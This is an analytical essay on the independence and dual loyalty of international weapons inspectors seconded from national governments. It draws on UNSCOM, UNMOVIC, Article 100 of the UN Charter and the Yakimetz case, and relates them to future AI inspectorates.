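# Vetting and loyalty of international inspectors seconded from national governments

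## Who inspectors work for: career staff, secondees and loaned experts

An international inspectorate checks whether states keep an agreement, usually one about weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, take samples, read records and question officials, and it reports their findings to the governments that set it up. The best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors.

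Member states, not inspectors, decide whether a state has broken its commitments. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, describes how they make this judgement in a governing body, partly on political grounds, using facts supplied by a permanent secretariat. Secretariat staff swear an oath to act in the interests of the organization rather than their own country. The arrangement works only if governments that distrust one another can all trust the secretariat's facts, so it matters who the inspectors are, who sent them and where they will work afterwards. Many come from an army, a ministry or a state laboratory, and some expect to return there. Researchers now designing inspectorates for artificial intelligence (AI) face the same staffing problem.

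### What an inspector gets to see

Iraq is the extreme case of access for inspectors, because after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War it had to accept almost any terms. The United Nations (2000) plan for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) provided for inspections without notice anywhere in the country, interviews with officials, samples for analysis abroad, and photography from the ground and the air. Inspectors also had the right to enter any facility and read any record. Most agreements grant far less access, but even a modest inspection can show an outsider how a plant works, who runs it and how well it is guarded.

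A rival government could use such knowledge for purposes unrelated to the treaty. By 1996 inspectors in Iraq were searching for hidden weapons documents among the security services and the Special Republican Guard. Buchanan (2001), the inspectors' spokesman, pointed out in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* that these were in essence the organizations that protected the state and its president. A map of where the inspectors had been therefore also partly showed how Saddam Hussein was protected.

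The inspectorate has its own secrets, above all where the next inspection will take place and what prompted it. Under the UNMOVIC plan, staff were to share the sites, objects and timing of inspections only with colleagues who needed to know. An inspected state would find that information very valuable. Findlay repeats a claim from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi weapons scientist, that Iraq tried to plant its own people in the IAEA secretariat, but adds that the claim rests on Hamza's word.

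Even a neutral inspector can pose a risk by learning how nuclear weapons are made. Findlay notes that the IAEA drew on inspectors from states that already had nuclear weapons to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme, so that staff from other states would not learn about weapons. The inspectors who posed the least risk of spreading this knowledge were therefore nationals of the powers with the strongest interest in the result.

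### Four kinds of inspector

Inspectorates can fill their teams in four ways. Career or fixed-term staff have a contract with the organization and no government post to return to. A seconded inspector is a national official who serves for a set period and keeps a right, or at least an expectation, of return to the home service. A loaned expert also works for the organization, but the sending state (the government that lends the person) still pays the salary. The IAEA calls these people cost-free experts, and the UN calls them gratis personnel. Two states may also send their own officials to inspect each other without an organization.

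The World Customs Organization does not inspect weapons, but it takes in national officials on both secondment and loan, and it has set out the difference in writing for its members. A seconded official signs a contract with the organization, which applies its own disciplinary rules and pays the salary from money the home administration has transferred in advance. A loaned official has no contract with the organization but signs an undertaking to work independently and confidentially. The home administration pays the loaned official directly and remains accountable for what the official does, and the organization discusses any disciplinary decision with that administration first. Under both arrangements, the home administration ideally draws up the shortlist, and the official stays in the home pension scheme.

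| Kind of inspector | Who selects the person? | Who pays? | Who may give instructions? | Who decides on the next job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or fixed-term staff | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | The inspectorate during the contract; afterwards any employer who makes an offer |
| Seconded inspector | The inspectorate, often from the sending state's shortlist | The inspectorate, sometimes with the sending state's money | The inspectorate | Usually the sending state |
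| Loaned expert | The inspectorate, often from the sending state's shortlist | The sending state | The inspectorate | Usually the sending state |
| Official of one party inspecting another | The sending state | The sending state | The sending state | The sending state |

Pay attracts most of the suspicion, but the table suggests that it is only one source of influence. A loaned expert who becomes a secondee gets a new paymaster and a proper contract, but the sending state still proposes the names and still holds the job to which the official will return. Unlike the other columns, the one on instructions records a rule that someone has promised to follow. Outsiders can check who pays an inspector more easily than whether a government is privately giving that inspector instructions.

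Inspectors who work as officials of one treaty party are in some ways the simplest case. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use this arrangement as their example of parties inspecting each other. Each side knew whom the visitors served and could guard its secrets accordingly. Divided loyalty becomes a problem only when an official of one state also swears to serve all the parties.

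One person may pass through several of these categories. A statistician whose recollections appear in a collection of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) came to the IAEA as a cost-free expert in 1982 to work on unreliable surveillance instruments. He went home in 1985 and returned in 1988 as a section head. He later took part in 15 inspections in Iraq.

Organizations borrow people because they are short of money and because the expertise is rare. Most people who know how to build a chemical weapon or a missile learned it while working for a government. Loans also cost the borrower little. Under a United Nations agreement text for gratis personnel, the donor government covers salary, allowances and insurance, and the UN pays only for official travel. Findlay accepts that such help fills gaps, but he warns that voluntary contributions expose an organization to the accusation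 that donors are buying influence. He thinks having a wide range of donors makes that accusation weaker. He also reports that cost-free experts at the IAEA have left without a proper handover, taking their knowledge with them.

### How often states use institutional inspectors

Two teams have used the arms control database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to count who carries out inspections. Both analysed the same 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015, so their figures are not independent. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, or 95%, rely on the parties' own inspectors. Of the multilateral mechanisms, 53% rely on the parties' own inspectors, 26% on a body created by the treaty, and 21% on an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a single figure for institutional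 inspectors of 47.4% in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones.

These multilateral figures agree, although they look different. Of the 99 mechanisms, 61 are bilateral and 38 are multilateral. The percentages correspond to 20 multilateral mechanisms for the parties' own inspectors, 10 for treaty bodies and 8 for outside bodies. The last two groups together make up 18 of the 38, or 47.4%, which is the useful figure for comparing institutions with parties. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. The lower number is preferable because it accompanies the cross-tabulation, but the choice does not affect the shares, which are based on mechanisms.

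Institutional bodies are roughly ten times as common in multilateral agreements as in bilateral ones, but even in multilateral agreements they do slightly less than half of the work. They matter most in the most politically charged cases. Chennery and colleagues found that they carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow an accusation, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the analysis came from a two-day research sprint. Still, the result is in the direction one would expect, because an accused state can dismiss its accuser's inspectors more easily than a neutral body's.

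For AI, Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight between governments and laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organization modeled on the OPCW. Neither count settles who should work in these bodies, because the categories separate parties from institutions but don't separate institutions that employ their own staff from those that borrow them from other employers.

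### Iraq: from borrowed staff to UN contracts

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments provided and paid its professional staff, Buchanan recalled. The UN payroll covered accounts clerks and secretaries, and an inspector in Iraq received about $100 a day from the UN for local costs. Britain had supplied people for 16 of the first 19 inspections, a minister said in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, and about 220 staff of its Ministry of Defence had served, according to Hansard (1999). UNSCOM's chairman chose the personnel, but only from the people governments offered. Charles Duelfer, the deputy chairman from 1993, came from the US State Department. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer, 2000), he explains that Washington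 put him forward with a couple of other names, that the chairman interviewed and picked him, and that everyone had regarded the deputy's post as American from the start. The UN called staff provided by governments seconded, but most were loaned experts in the stricter sense because their governments paid them.

UNSCOM was accused of serving American intelligence. In Findlay's account, the Security Council disbanded it because its relationship with Western intelligence agencies looked too close, and on 17 December 1999 the Council voted to replace it with UNMOVIC. Under the United Nations plan, most of the new staff were to be UN employees, on UN pay and bound by Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. Specialists called in for single inspections would also get UN contracts. The chairman could accept cost-free experts only in special circumstances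 and with express approval, and intelligence was to flow only from governments to the inspectorate. UNSCOM veterans still on government contracts could apply for the new posts in open competition. Hansard records that a minister told Parliament in 2002 that UNMOVIC had no obligation to tell the British government which Britons it meant to hire.

Money made this possible but does not fully explain it. UNSCOM had to appeal for funds in its early years, while UNMOVIC was funded from a share of Iraq's oil revenue. But UNSCOM also received a share of that revenue from 1996 and, according to Buchanan, took in more than it spent, yet it kept borrowing its experts. A contract also could not change a recruit's background. Time magazine looked at the 302 people UNMOVIC had recruited from 49 countries and found university and industry scientists alongside military officers and staff of military research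 establishments.

### Bias, leaks and the reputation of a spy

People who object to lent inspectors may have any of three things in mind, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

One risk is that an inspector sees, or reports, what suits the sending state, which can happen without any secret order. Sellström, a former chief inspector with UNSCOM, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that qualified staff often come from the West because experienced people are scarce elsewhere, and that many non-Western states therefore see the whole system as biased. He thinks the wish to topple Saddam Hussein made Western intelligence services lose their objectivity and give UNSCOM one story of non-compliance after another. On a later inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, he worked with investigators who thought the culprit was obvious and refused to consider any other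 explanation, a mistake that even an inspector with a proper UN contract can make.

Inspectors may also leak secrets to people at home, which can do harm even when their findings are entirely accurate. Buchanan's interviewer remarked that UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had acknowledged that some information might reach the inspectors' governments. Buchanan answered that this was "impossible to police". The interviewer distinguished between information that helped to disarm Iraq and information that someone might use to kill its president. The distinction is sensible, but the inspectorate cannot control how others use information once it has leaked.

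Inspectors may also be suspected of spying, whether or not they are spies. Duelfer recalled that in autumn 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors and UNSCOM pulled its people out. IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997) reports that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, rejected the charge of American dominance as "distasteful and wrong", but within days was raising the possibility of a more international team. The suspicion thus affected staffing before anyone had proved it. Buchanan thought it was unfair to the thousands of people who had done hard and dangerous work, but admitted that he did not know how much of the spying story was true. An inspectorate can hardly clear its own staff of such suspicion, because the sending state holds the evidence. Buchanan said the American government sometimes replied that it did not talk about such issues, and that nobody openly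 called the allegations nonsense.

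## The duty of independence in Article 100 of the UN Charter

Governments have tried to address such suspicion through Article 100 of the 1945 *UN Charter*, which binds both UN staff and member states. In performing their duties, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority. They must also refrain from any action that might reflect on their position as international officials "responsible only to the Organization". Each member state must respect the exclusively international character of the staff's responsibilities and not seek to influence how staff carry them out.

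Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, and the "paramount consideration" must be the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. The UN must also pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture he gave at Oxford while he was UN Secretary-General, Hammarskjöld (1961) argued that the drafters meant ability to come before geography, and that they did not intend geographical spread to give each political system its own representatives. Weapons expertise is scarce, so it is hard for inspectorates to satisfy both aims.

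Each official also takes an oath of office. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024) quotes a 1954 account of the oath by the International Civil Service Advisory Board, a group of nine experts. Officials promise not to "seek or accept instructions" about their official duties from any government or other outside authority, and must keep to the spirit of the promise as well as its letter. The board wrote "accept" where the Charter has "receive", which is more practical because an inspector cannot avoid receiving a telephone call but can decide whether to act on it.

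### From river tolls to the Charter

Some of the earliest international inspectors had no duty of independence. In 1804 the French and Holy Roman Empires agreed on common tolls for ships on the Rhine and set up a joint administration, with inspectors and toll agents along the river. Tavadian recounts that the staff of such river commissions took instructions from their own governments. A later commission for the Danube gave its staff somewhat more independence. From 1878 its member states recognized the international character of the staff and let the commission appoint them.

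The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, nearly began with national staffs too. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Allied powers' first choice for Secretary-General, planned for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, who would take turns serving the League's Council. Sir Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General, instead built a single international secretariat, although the League's founding treaty did not say the secretariat should be international. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, wrote in a report quoted by Hammarskjöld that officials, once appointed, became "for the time being the servants only of the League of Nations", which left open what they would owe the League after they went home.

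The League's staff regulations forbade officials to seek or receive instructions from governments, and in 1932 the League added a declaration of loyalty. But Tavadian points out that no League instrument obliged member states to leave the staff alone. Pressure from the German and Italian Fascists then showed how a government could weaken its nationals' loyalty to the League. Hammarskjöld gives that experience as a reason why the Charter puts a duty on governments as well as officials. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the text, and the founding conference accepted it unanimously. At a later meeting in London to prepare the new organization, a large majority of delegates rejected a proposal to require the consent of the candidate's government for every appointment.

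The Advisory Board's 1954 report grouped an official's duties under four standards: integrity, loyalty, independence and impartiality. The report was not binding, but the UN later turned its standards into staff rules, and other organizations drew on them.

### Inspectorates outside Article 100

Article 100 applied to UNMOVIC's inspectors because they worked for the UN. The IAEA and the OPCW are separate organizations, so their inspectors' duty of independence comes from those organizations' own treaties and staff rules. Tavadian examined the founding documents, staff regulations and codes of conduct of 35 randomly selected organizations. Independence appears in all 35, integrity in 34, loyalty in 33 and impartiality in 31. Tavadian counts the OPCW among the 28 organizations that have all four, based on its staff regulations and interim staff rules. The sample does not include the IAEA, but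 Tavadian lists its 1957 headquarters agreement with Austria among the instruments that help protect an organization's independence.

He also argues that independence has become a general principle of law, which would bind an organization even if its founding treaty did not mention it. He observes that courts have linked staff independence to the proper working of organizations, for example in a 2003 judgement in a case against the OPCW. Treaties and national laws nearly always guarantee some independence. He adds that states spent two centuries moving away from secretariats under national control.

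The argument is plausible, and he puts it cautiously, but his own findings limit its use. Organizations agree that officials may not favour one state over another, but they differ on much else, including how freely officials may mix with national delegates. Such a general principle would not tell inspectors whether to take a call from their home ministry. The drafters of a treaty creating a new inspectorate would do better to include both halves of Article 100. The half that binds states matters more here, because the League's experience shows that staff regulations alone leave governments free to interfere.

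### What independence does and does not cover

Independence, as the board uses the term, means that officials do their official work without instructions or influence from any authority outside the organization. It concerns only the source of a decision, so an independent decision can still be wrong, biased or dishonest. Other duties cover those faults. The table applies the four standards, and the separate duty of confidentiality, to an inspector's work.

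| Duty | What an inspector must do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Take no instructions about official work from anyone outside the inspectorate | Asking the home ministry how to word a finding |
| Impartiality | Treat all states without bias and show restraint in expressing opinions | Going easy on an ally out of sympathy |
| Integrity | Be honest and keep private interests out of the work | Claiming expenses for a journey that never took place |
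| Loyalty | Serve the organization's interests and preserve its trust | Attacking the inspectorate's policy in a newspaper |
| Confidentiality | Keep non-public information learned on the job from outsiders | Showing a friend photographs of a site |

One act can breach several of these duties, but real cases show that an official can also breach one without breaching another. Peter Galbraith, an American who was a deputy head of the UN mission in Afghanistan, told a newspaper in 2009 that he disagreed with his chief about how to handle electoral fraud. The Secretary-General ended his contract, and the UN Dispute Tribunal upheld the decision. Tavadian uses the case to show that officials can be disloyal even when they believe they are serving the organization. Galbraith's offence was to air his own opinion, so his independence was not at issue.

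Officials can also fail to be impartial without any order from a government, if they already put their country's interests first. In 2017 a UN under-secretary-general who had been a Chinese diplomat had a Uighur activist expelled from a UN forum. He later told Chinese state television that on matters of sovereignty and security "we will undoubtedly defend our country's interests". Failures of integrity may have less to do with foreign influence. The head of the UN Environment Programme resigned in 2018 after an audit found that he had spent almost $500,000 on flights and hotels in 22 months, which harmed the organization without serving any government.

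According to United Nations records, the Secretary-General told a committee of the General Assembly in 1986 that independence was a means for officials to stay impartial, and that impartiality won them the trust of member states.

Tavadian classes spying mainly as disloyalty, because spies usually collect secrets unrelated to their official work. A personnel officer who tries to obtain military documents, for example, takes no outside instructions on how to manage personnel. This reasoning does not apply to inspectors, because foreign governments often want the information that inspectors collect on duty. A government may also ask an inspector to look more closely at a particular building. An inspector who agrees lets an outside authority direct the inspection, and so breaches independence as well as loyalty and confidentiality.

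### Duties that run through the organization

Tavadian argues that officials and member states owe each other no duties directly under Article 100, although the article seems at first to create them. On this reading, officials owe their duties to the organization, and the organization and its member states owe duties to each other.

He reaches this conclusion by asking which law could govern a direct duty. If it were national administrative law, a government could enforce the duty in its own courts and pressure officials by threatening to sue them. International law does not fit either, because it gives individuals their own rights and duties only in special fields such as human rights and investment protection. He therefore sees the organization as a buffer between officials and governments, and regards the absence of direct duties as part of independence. Tavadian adds that each member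 state owes the duty not to undermine the secretariat to all the other member states.

Under this arrangement, an inspected state whose secrets have leaked can complain about the inspector to the inspectorate, and it can accuse the sending state of breaking a promise to the other members. These rules give the inspected state no claim against the inspector personally. The sending state may not call the inspector to account for a finding it dislikes.

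The line describes career staff better than seconded staff. A seconded expert's home administration pays their salary and may have a say in their discipline. Tavadian argues that secondment lets the sending government keep some influence, and recommends that officials cut all links with their national service before they take up an international post, which seconded inspectors by definition have not done.

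### Khrushchev's objection

In April 1961 the American columnist Walter Lippmann reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told him in an interview in Moscow that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that the Soviet government no longer believed an international civil servant could be impartial. The Soviet Union was then accusing Hammarskjöld of bias in the Congo crisis, so he was also defending himself when he replied at Oxford on 30 May.

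He conceded that officials have sympathies, interests and ideals, but said their duty, like that of judges, is to know them and keep them from influencing what they do. At a press conference two weeks later, he said that there may be no neutral man, but a man of integrity can carry out neutral actions.

He also separated two meanings of neutrality. The first, which some critics wanted from international officials, is never taking a stand on a political question. He argued that the Charter rules this out because it allows member states to give the Secretary-General tasks on which they will later disagree. The second, which the Charter requires, is carrying out such tasks uninfluenced by any national interest or ideology. An inspector who reports a violation has taken a stand that one government will resent, but may still be neutral in the second sense.

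Hammarskjöld said that officials could draw on outside supports for their judgement, such as the decisions of UN bodies, the general rules of law, and advisory committees of governments with differing interests, but that such judgement was ultimately a question of conscience. This is weak assurance for a rival government, which cannot examine an inspector's conscience. Inspectorates can offer stronger assurance when the evidence is physical, because a second laboratory can test a sample without trusting the person who took it.

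The comparison with judges is also limited because a judge does not normally go back to work for one of the parties. Hammarskjöld accepted that a national official on loan for a year or two was in a different position, psychologically and perhaps politically, from a career official. He cited the commission that prepared the UN in 1945, which held that staff temporarily released by national administrations, and dependent on them for their future, could not be expected to fully put the international interest first. Hammarskjöld thought a reasonable number of seconded officials was useful for particular tasks, but feared serious strain if short-term staff made up more than about a third of the secretariat. UNSCOM, which borrowed its professional staff, far exceeded that share.

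In 1986, by contrast, the Secretary-General held that independence did not necessarily depend on a permanent appointment, according to United Nations records. He thought it required that officials answer only to the Secretary-General and know that they were safe from interference, prosecution and imprisonment. Such protection addresses threats, but a seconded inspector may also hope for a promotion at home, and immunity does not remove that hope. Khrushchev's remark is therefore unconvincing as a claim about everyone, but it should be taken seriously for people whose next employer has a stake in the result.

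### Three cases

A home ministry might telephone one of its nationals in an inspectorate and ask for an early view of a finding. If Article 100 applies, this request is questionable. It is not obviously an attempt to influence the inspector, but the article also requires states to respect the "exclusively international character" of the inspector's responsibilities, and a ministry that uses an inspector as its own source shows little respect for it.

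For the inspector, the ban on instructions applies clearly only if the ministry gives an order and the inspector obeys. If the ministry merely asks, two other rules are more useful. One is the clause in Article 100 against actions that might reflect on an official's position. The other is the rule on discretion, which Tavadian paraphrases from the staff regulations of the UN and several other organizations. It bars staff from giving any outside party information they know through their position and know to be unpublished. This rule covers the early view exactly, whoever started the conversation. An inspector who refuses to answer breaks none of these rules.

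An early view is valuable partly because it leaves time to press for changes. In 2021 outside investigators reported that World Bank officials had altered data in a ranking of business regulations to the benefit of China and Saudi Arabia. Before publication, Chinese officials had stepped up their contacts with the Bank's leaders and remarked that "everyone would be relieved" if China's ranking improved. The remark was not phrased as an instruction, but Tavadian treats the Bank's response as a failure of independence. He is right to, because a ban limited to explicit orders would be easy to evade.

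If the inspector volunteers the information without being asked, nobody has sought or received an instruction, so that part of Article 100 does not apply. It is also hard to say that a government has broken its promise merely by listening. The clause on an official's position and the rule on discretion still cover the inspector. Tavadian writes that an official who makes an unauthorized disclosure to the home government is disloyal and dishonest and also fails to act independently and impartially. The charge of disloyalty is the most secure. The charge of lacking independence is weaker if independence means freedom from outside instructions, because the inspector acted on personal initiative.

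A disciplinary case from the 1980s suggests that tribunals need not read the wording so strictly. A UN official had given colleagues a government's unofficial draft proposal without telling them its source or getting permission from his superiors. The Secretary-General found that the official had let himself become an unauthorized channel between a delegation and the secretariat, and censured him in writing. According to United Nations records, the UN Administrative Tribunal upheld the censure and restated the basic obligations of Article 100. The case summary mentions no order from the delegation. Although the information flowed into the secretariat rather than out of it, the reasoning would also fit an inspector who acts as a private channel to a ministry.

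Article 100 is almost no help when an inspector finishes a term, returns to the home ministry and is debriefed. Its ban on instructions covers "the staff" in "the performance of their duties", and former inspectors are not staff and have no such duties. The states' promise concerns the responsibilities of serving officials, so it does not clearly forbid the ministry to question them after they leave. The inspected state's protection then depends on whether the inspectorate's secrecy rule, or an undertaking that the inspector signed, still applies after the contract ends.

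Such a clause should expressly cover disclosures to the former inspector's own government, since an official who has returned to a ministry may feel obliged to answer superiors. Governments could make a matching promise not to ask. Even then, secrecy rules can protect a document or a measurement more easily than a general sense of how a plant works or how the inspectorate chooses its sites, because the inspector keeps that knowledge after leaving.

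The UN's old rule on honours also stopped applying when a staff member left the organization. In 1987 its Legal Counsel considered whether a staff member could accept the Légion d'honneur, which France wished to award for earlier government service. The staff regulations forbade honours from governments, except for war service, and left the Secretary-General no discretion. But the Legal Counsel concluded that the staff member could accept the decoration after leaving the UN, which meant that a government could still reward a helpful official once the official had left.

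### Enforcement

The organization can punish its own staff with anything from a written censure to dismissal, and staff can challenge the decision before an administrative tribunal. Its power to punish weakens when a staff member leaves. The European Commission tried to withhold pension benefits from Édith Cresson, a former commissioner who had given improper appointments and contracts to acquaintances. An inspectorate would often have no pension to withhold from a seconded inspector who had stayed in the home pension scheme.

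Dismissal also does less harm to an official if a government can offer them another job. The International Organization for Migration dismissed its director in Ethiopia after someone leaked recordings of an unauthorized interview about the war in Tigray. Tavadian reports that the Ethiopian government later rewarded her with a post representing a regional body at the African Union.

The organization can do much less against a state that breaches its obligations under Article 100. In the late 1980s the Secretary-General reported growing interference with UN officials, including arrests, special taxes and limits on travel. In response, the General Assembly repeatedly appealed to governments. The toughest measure in UN records from those years, dating from 1987, covered arrests and detentions that clearly violated an official's immunity. If the employing organization could not fulfil its obligations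 to the official, the Secretary-General was to ask the heads of UN agencies to suspend all but humanitarian operations in that country.

Suspending inspections would be a poor way for an inspectorate to respond to interference. An inspected state that interferes may want inspections to stop, and stopping them in one country would not punish another state that has been telephoning the inspectors it sent there. The inspectorate could refuse further candidates from the sending state, provided that it can find the same expertise elsewhere.

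## Secondment and dual loyalty

A seconded inspector owes the inspectorate a duty of independence while a government keeps a job open for them at home. The leading legal case on this dual loyalty concerns Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official at the United Nations who broke with his government in 1983 and lost his UN post at the end of that year. He was a translator and later a planner, not an inspector, but his case involved the same Charter articles that later bound the UN's inspectors in Iraq.

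### The Yakimetz case

Yakimetz first worked in the UN's Russian translation service from 1969 to 1974. In July 1977 a Soviet diplomat recommended rehiring him, and the UN offered him a five-year contract on secondment from the Soviet government. These dates come from a written statement by the Secretary-General, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*. The letter of appointment, however, did not mention secondment and listed "None" under special conditions. Near the end of the five years, the UN asked the Soviet mission to help obtain its government's consent to one more year. The mission agreed, and the new letter described him as on secondment.

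On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's superior told him that it would be in the office's interest to keep him after his contract ended in December. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States. On 10 February he resigned from the Soviet foreign ministry and assured the Secretary-General that he wanted to keep serving the UN. The UN put him on paid leave and, in March, told him to stay out of its buildings. He continued his assignments elsewhere, received a promotion in June, and rejoined his section that summer when it moved to rented offices across the street. In November the UN told him that it would not extend his contract. His superior strongly recommended an extension, but the contract ended on 26 December.

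Yakimetz relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution under which staff who had completed five years of good service on fixed-term contracts were to receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN's personnel chief replied that, unlike most staff, Yakimetz had a contract based on a secondment, so he could expect no renewal unless all the original parties took part. According to the United Nations' *Decisions and advisory opinions of international tribunals* (1987), the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

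Yakimetz took his complaint to the UN Administrative Tribunal. In June 1984 all its members agreed that he had no legal expectancy of further employment. The UN, the Soviet government and Yakimetz had all treated his contracts as secondments, and the Tribunal held that changing that arrangement required the agreement of all three. His resignation from Soviet service therefore did not make him an ordinary UN employee.

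The Tribunal had taken a related position twenty years earlier, in the Higgins case of 1964. According to United Nations records, it held that the organizations concerned could not change the terms of a secondment at their sole discretion. Such a rule can protect seconded officials from employers who rearrange their careers without asking them, but the need for everyone's consent kept Yakimetz tied to a government he had publicly left.

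The Tribunal's members disagreed about whether the UN had properly considered Yakimetz for a career post. The majority inferred that it had but, according to the United Nations (1984) summary of the judgement, were dissatisfied that the Secretary-General had not recorded this early enough or in specific terms. The Tribunal's president, Ustor, wrote separately that Yakimetz was not eligible for consideration. Kean, who dissented, thought the UN had illegally denied Yakimetz his right to be considered.

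The majority also cited a "widely held belief" that officials who break with their country no longer meet the conditions for UN employment. The belief came from remarks by some delegates in a 1953 committee, and the General Assembly never adopted it in a resolution. Applied strictly, it would require international officials to be on good terms with their own governments, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's requirement that they answer only to the organization.

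### The World Court's opinion

A review committee of member states referred the judgement to the International Court of Justice by sixteen votes to nine, with one abstention. The Soviet Union voted against. In its advisory opinion of 27 May 1987, the Court held unanimously that the Tribunal had not failed to deal with the question of whether there was a legal obstacle to further employment. By eleven votes to three, it also held that the Tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter.

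The Court found the Tribunal's treatment of the obstacle unclear, but read it as implicitly holding that none existed. The Secretary-General could have offered Yakimetz a career post, as he himself had conceded, but was not required to. He had also denied that fixed-term staff, seconded or not, were contractually obliged to maintain a relationship with a national government.

The judges were much less willing to ask what had motivated the Secretary-General. They said their task was not to retry the case, and they let stand the Tribunal's finding that he had given Yakimetz reasonable consideration. They accepted that the Tribunal could have concluded instead, from the officials' statements, that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than the Secretary-General was ready to admit. But they held that misjudging this would not have been an error about the Charter. The Court also saw no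 evidence that a member state had broken its promise not to influence the staff, and thought the Tribunal could not have ruled on such a breach anyway.

On this reading, a sending state must agree to any extension of a secondment, but it has no legal veto over a new appointment once the secondment ends. In practice it has more influence, because the head of the organization can let an official go without explaining how much the government's wishes mattered, and the official then has to prove what the head's reasons were. A seconded inspector who expects a dispute with the home government therefore cannot count on a new appointment at the inspectorate.

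### Schwebel's dissent

Schwebel (1987), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, thought the evidence plainly supported the opposite conclusion. In its December letter, the UN had given the secondment as its reason for not forwarding Yakimetz's name for a career post. Schwebel doubted that the Secretary-General could have been giving every reasonable consideration to a man he would not allow into the cafeteria. He also noted that the UN never answered Yakimetz's formal January 1984 application for a permanent post.

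Schwebel's argument about Article 100 is the most useful part of the dissent for inspectorates. He thought that the Secretary-General had given the Soviet position decisive weight and so let a government make a decision that belonged to the organization, though he did not claim that the Secretary-General had taken instructions from Moscow. In his view, this breached the duty to avoid actions that might reflect on an international official's position. An organization can thus compromise its independence by assuming that it needs a government's permission, even if the government has given no order.

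Schwebel drew support from the Court's 1949 advisory opinion on compensation for injured UN agents. The Court had reasoned that agents should not have to rely on their own state for protection while doing UN work, because this might compromise their independence. Dependence on a government for a career should cause more concern than dependence on it for a possible compensation claim. He also cited the International Labour Organisation tribunal's judgement in the Rosescu case, which concerned a Romanian at the IAEA whose contract the agency did not renew after Romania objected.

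He rejected the idea that a break with one's country casts doubt on one's fitness for international service. In some circumstances, he wrote, a change of nationality might even show that an official was trying to avoid government instructions. Yakimetz alleged that this was so in his case, and Schwebel observed that nobody had refuted or denied it.

The other two dissenters reached similar results. According to the Court's summary, *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987), Sir Robert Jennings objected that the Secretary-General had given no evidence of how he made his decision, and that accepting his word would undermine judicial control of officials' discretion. Jens Evensen thought the Tribunal had wrongly treated government consent as a paramount consideration in career appointments.

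Schwebel endorsed a definition of secondment that Canada had put to the Court, under which an individual makes his services available to the UN and the member state grants him a right to return to his previous job. The state's views may be relevant when the UN decides on a secondment, but the UN would breach the Charter if it refused solely because the state did not consent.

| Reading of the law | Can the sending state block a longer secondment? | Can it block a new appointment? |
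|---|---|---|
| Ustor | Yes | Yes |
| Tribunal majority, as the Court understood it | Yes | No, but the organization need not offer one |
| Schwebel, following Canada | Not by withholding consent alone | Not by withholding consent alone |

Schwebel is more convincing on the facts, since the one document written at the time gives the secondment as the reason. Out of caution, the majority left the legal question of consent largely unanswered. Sending states have a fair interest in getting scarce specialists back, and might lend fewer people if organizations could keep them. The Canadian definition takes some account of that interest by giving officials a right to return, which they may decline to use.

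Schwebel also asked whether a state may lawfully insist that all of its nationals at the UN be seconded. In 1986 every Soviet national in the Secretariat had a fixed-term contract, compared with 18.5% of French staff, 16.4% of Americans and 14% of Britons. Some people on fixed-term contracts have no government job to return to, so these figures overstate the share of secondees in the Western groups. Schwebel welcomed a recommendation by a group of government experts that no more than half of any country's nationals should have fixed-term contracts. For an inspectorate, a cap applied only to the staff as a whole would not be enough if one rival state filled all its places with people it could recall.

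### The argument from return

Distrust of seconded inspectors often rests on a claim about where they will work next. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The official expects to go home.
2. The home agency controls the official's next post.
3. The home agency can learn what the official did.
4. The home agency wants something that the inspectorate does not.
5. Nothing inside the inspectorate prevents the official from providing it.

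If all five hold, the official has a reason and an opportunity to serve the home agency. The official may still not do so, because people sometimes act against their career interests. Yakimetz, for example, gave up his post in the Soviet foreign ministry and put his UN post at risk.

Secondees usually expect to go home, since a right of return distinguishes them from other temporary staff. But the expectation varies in strength. A chemist near retirement may care far less than a young officer about what the ministry offers next. Some secondees hope to stay in international work, which gives them a reason to impress the inspectorate.

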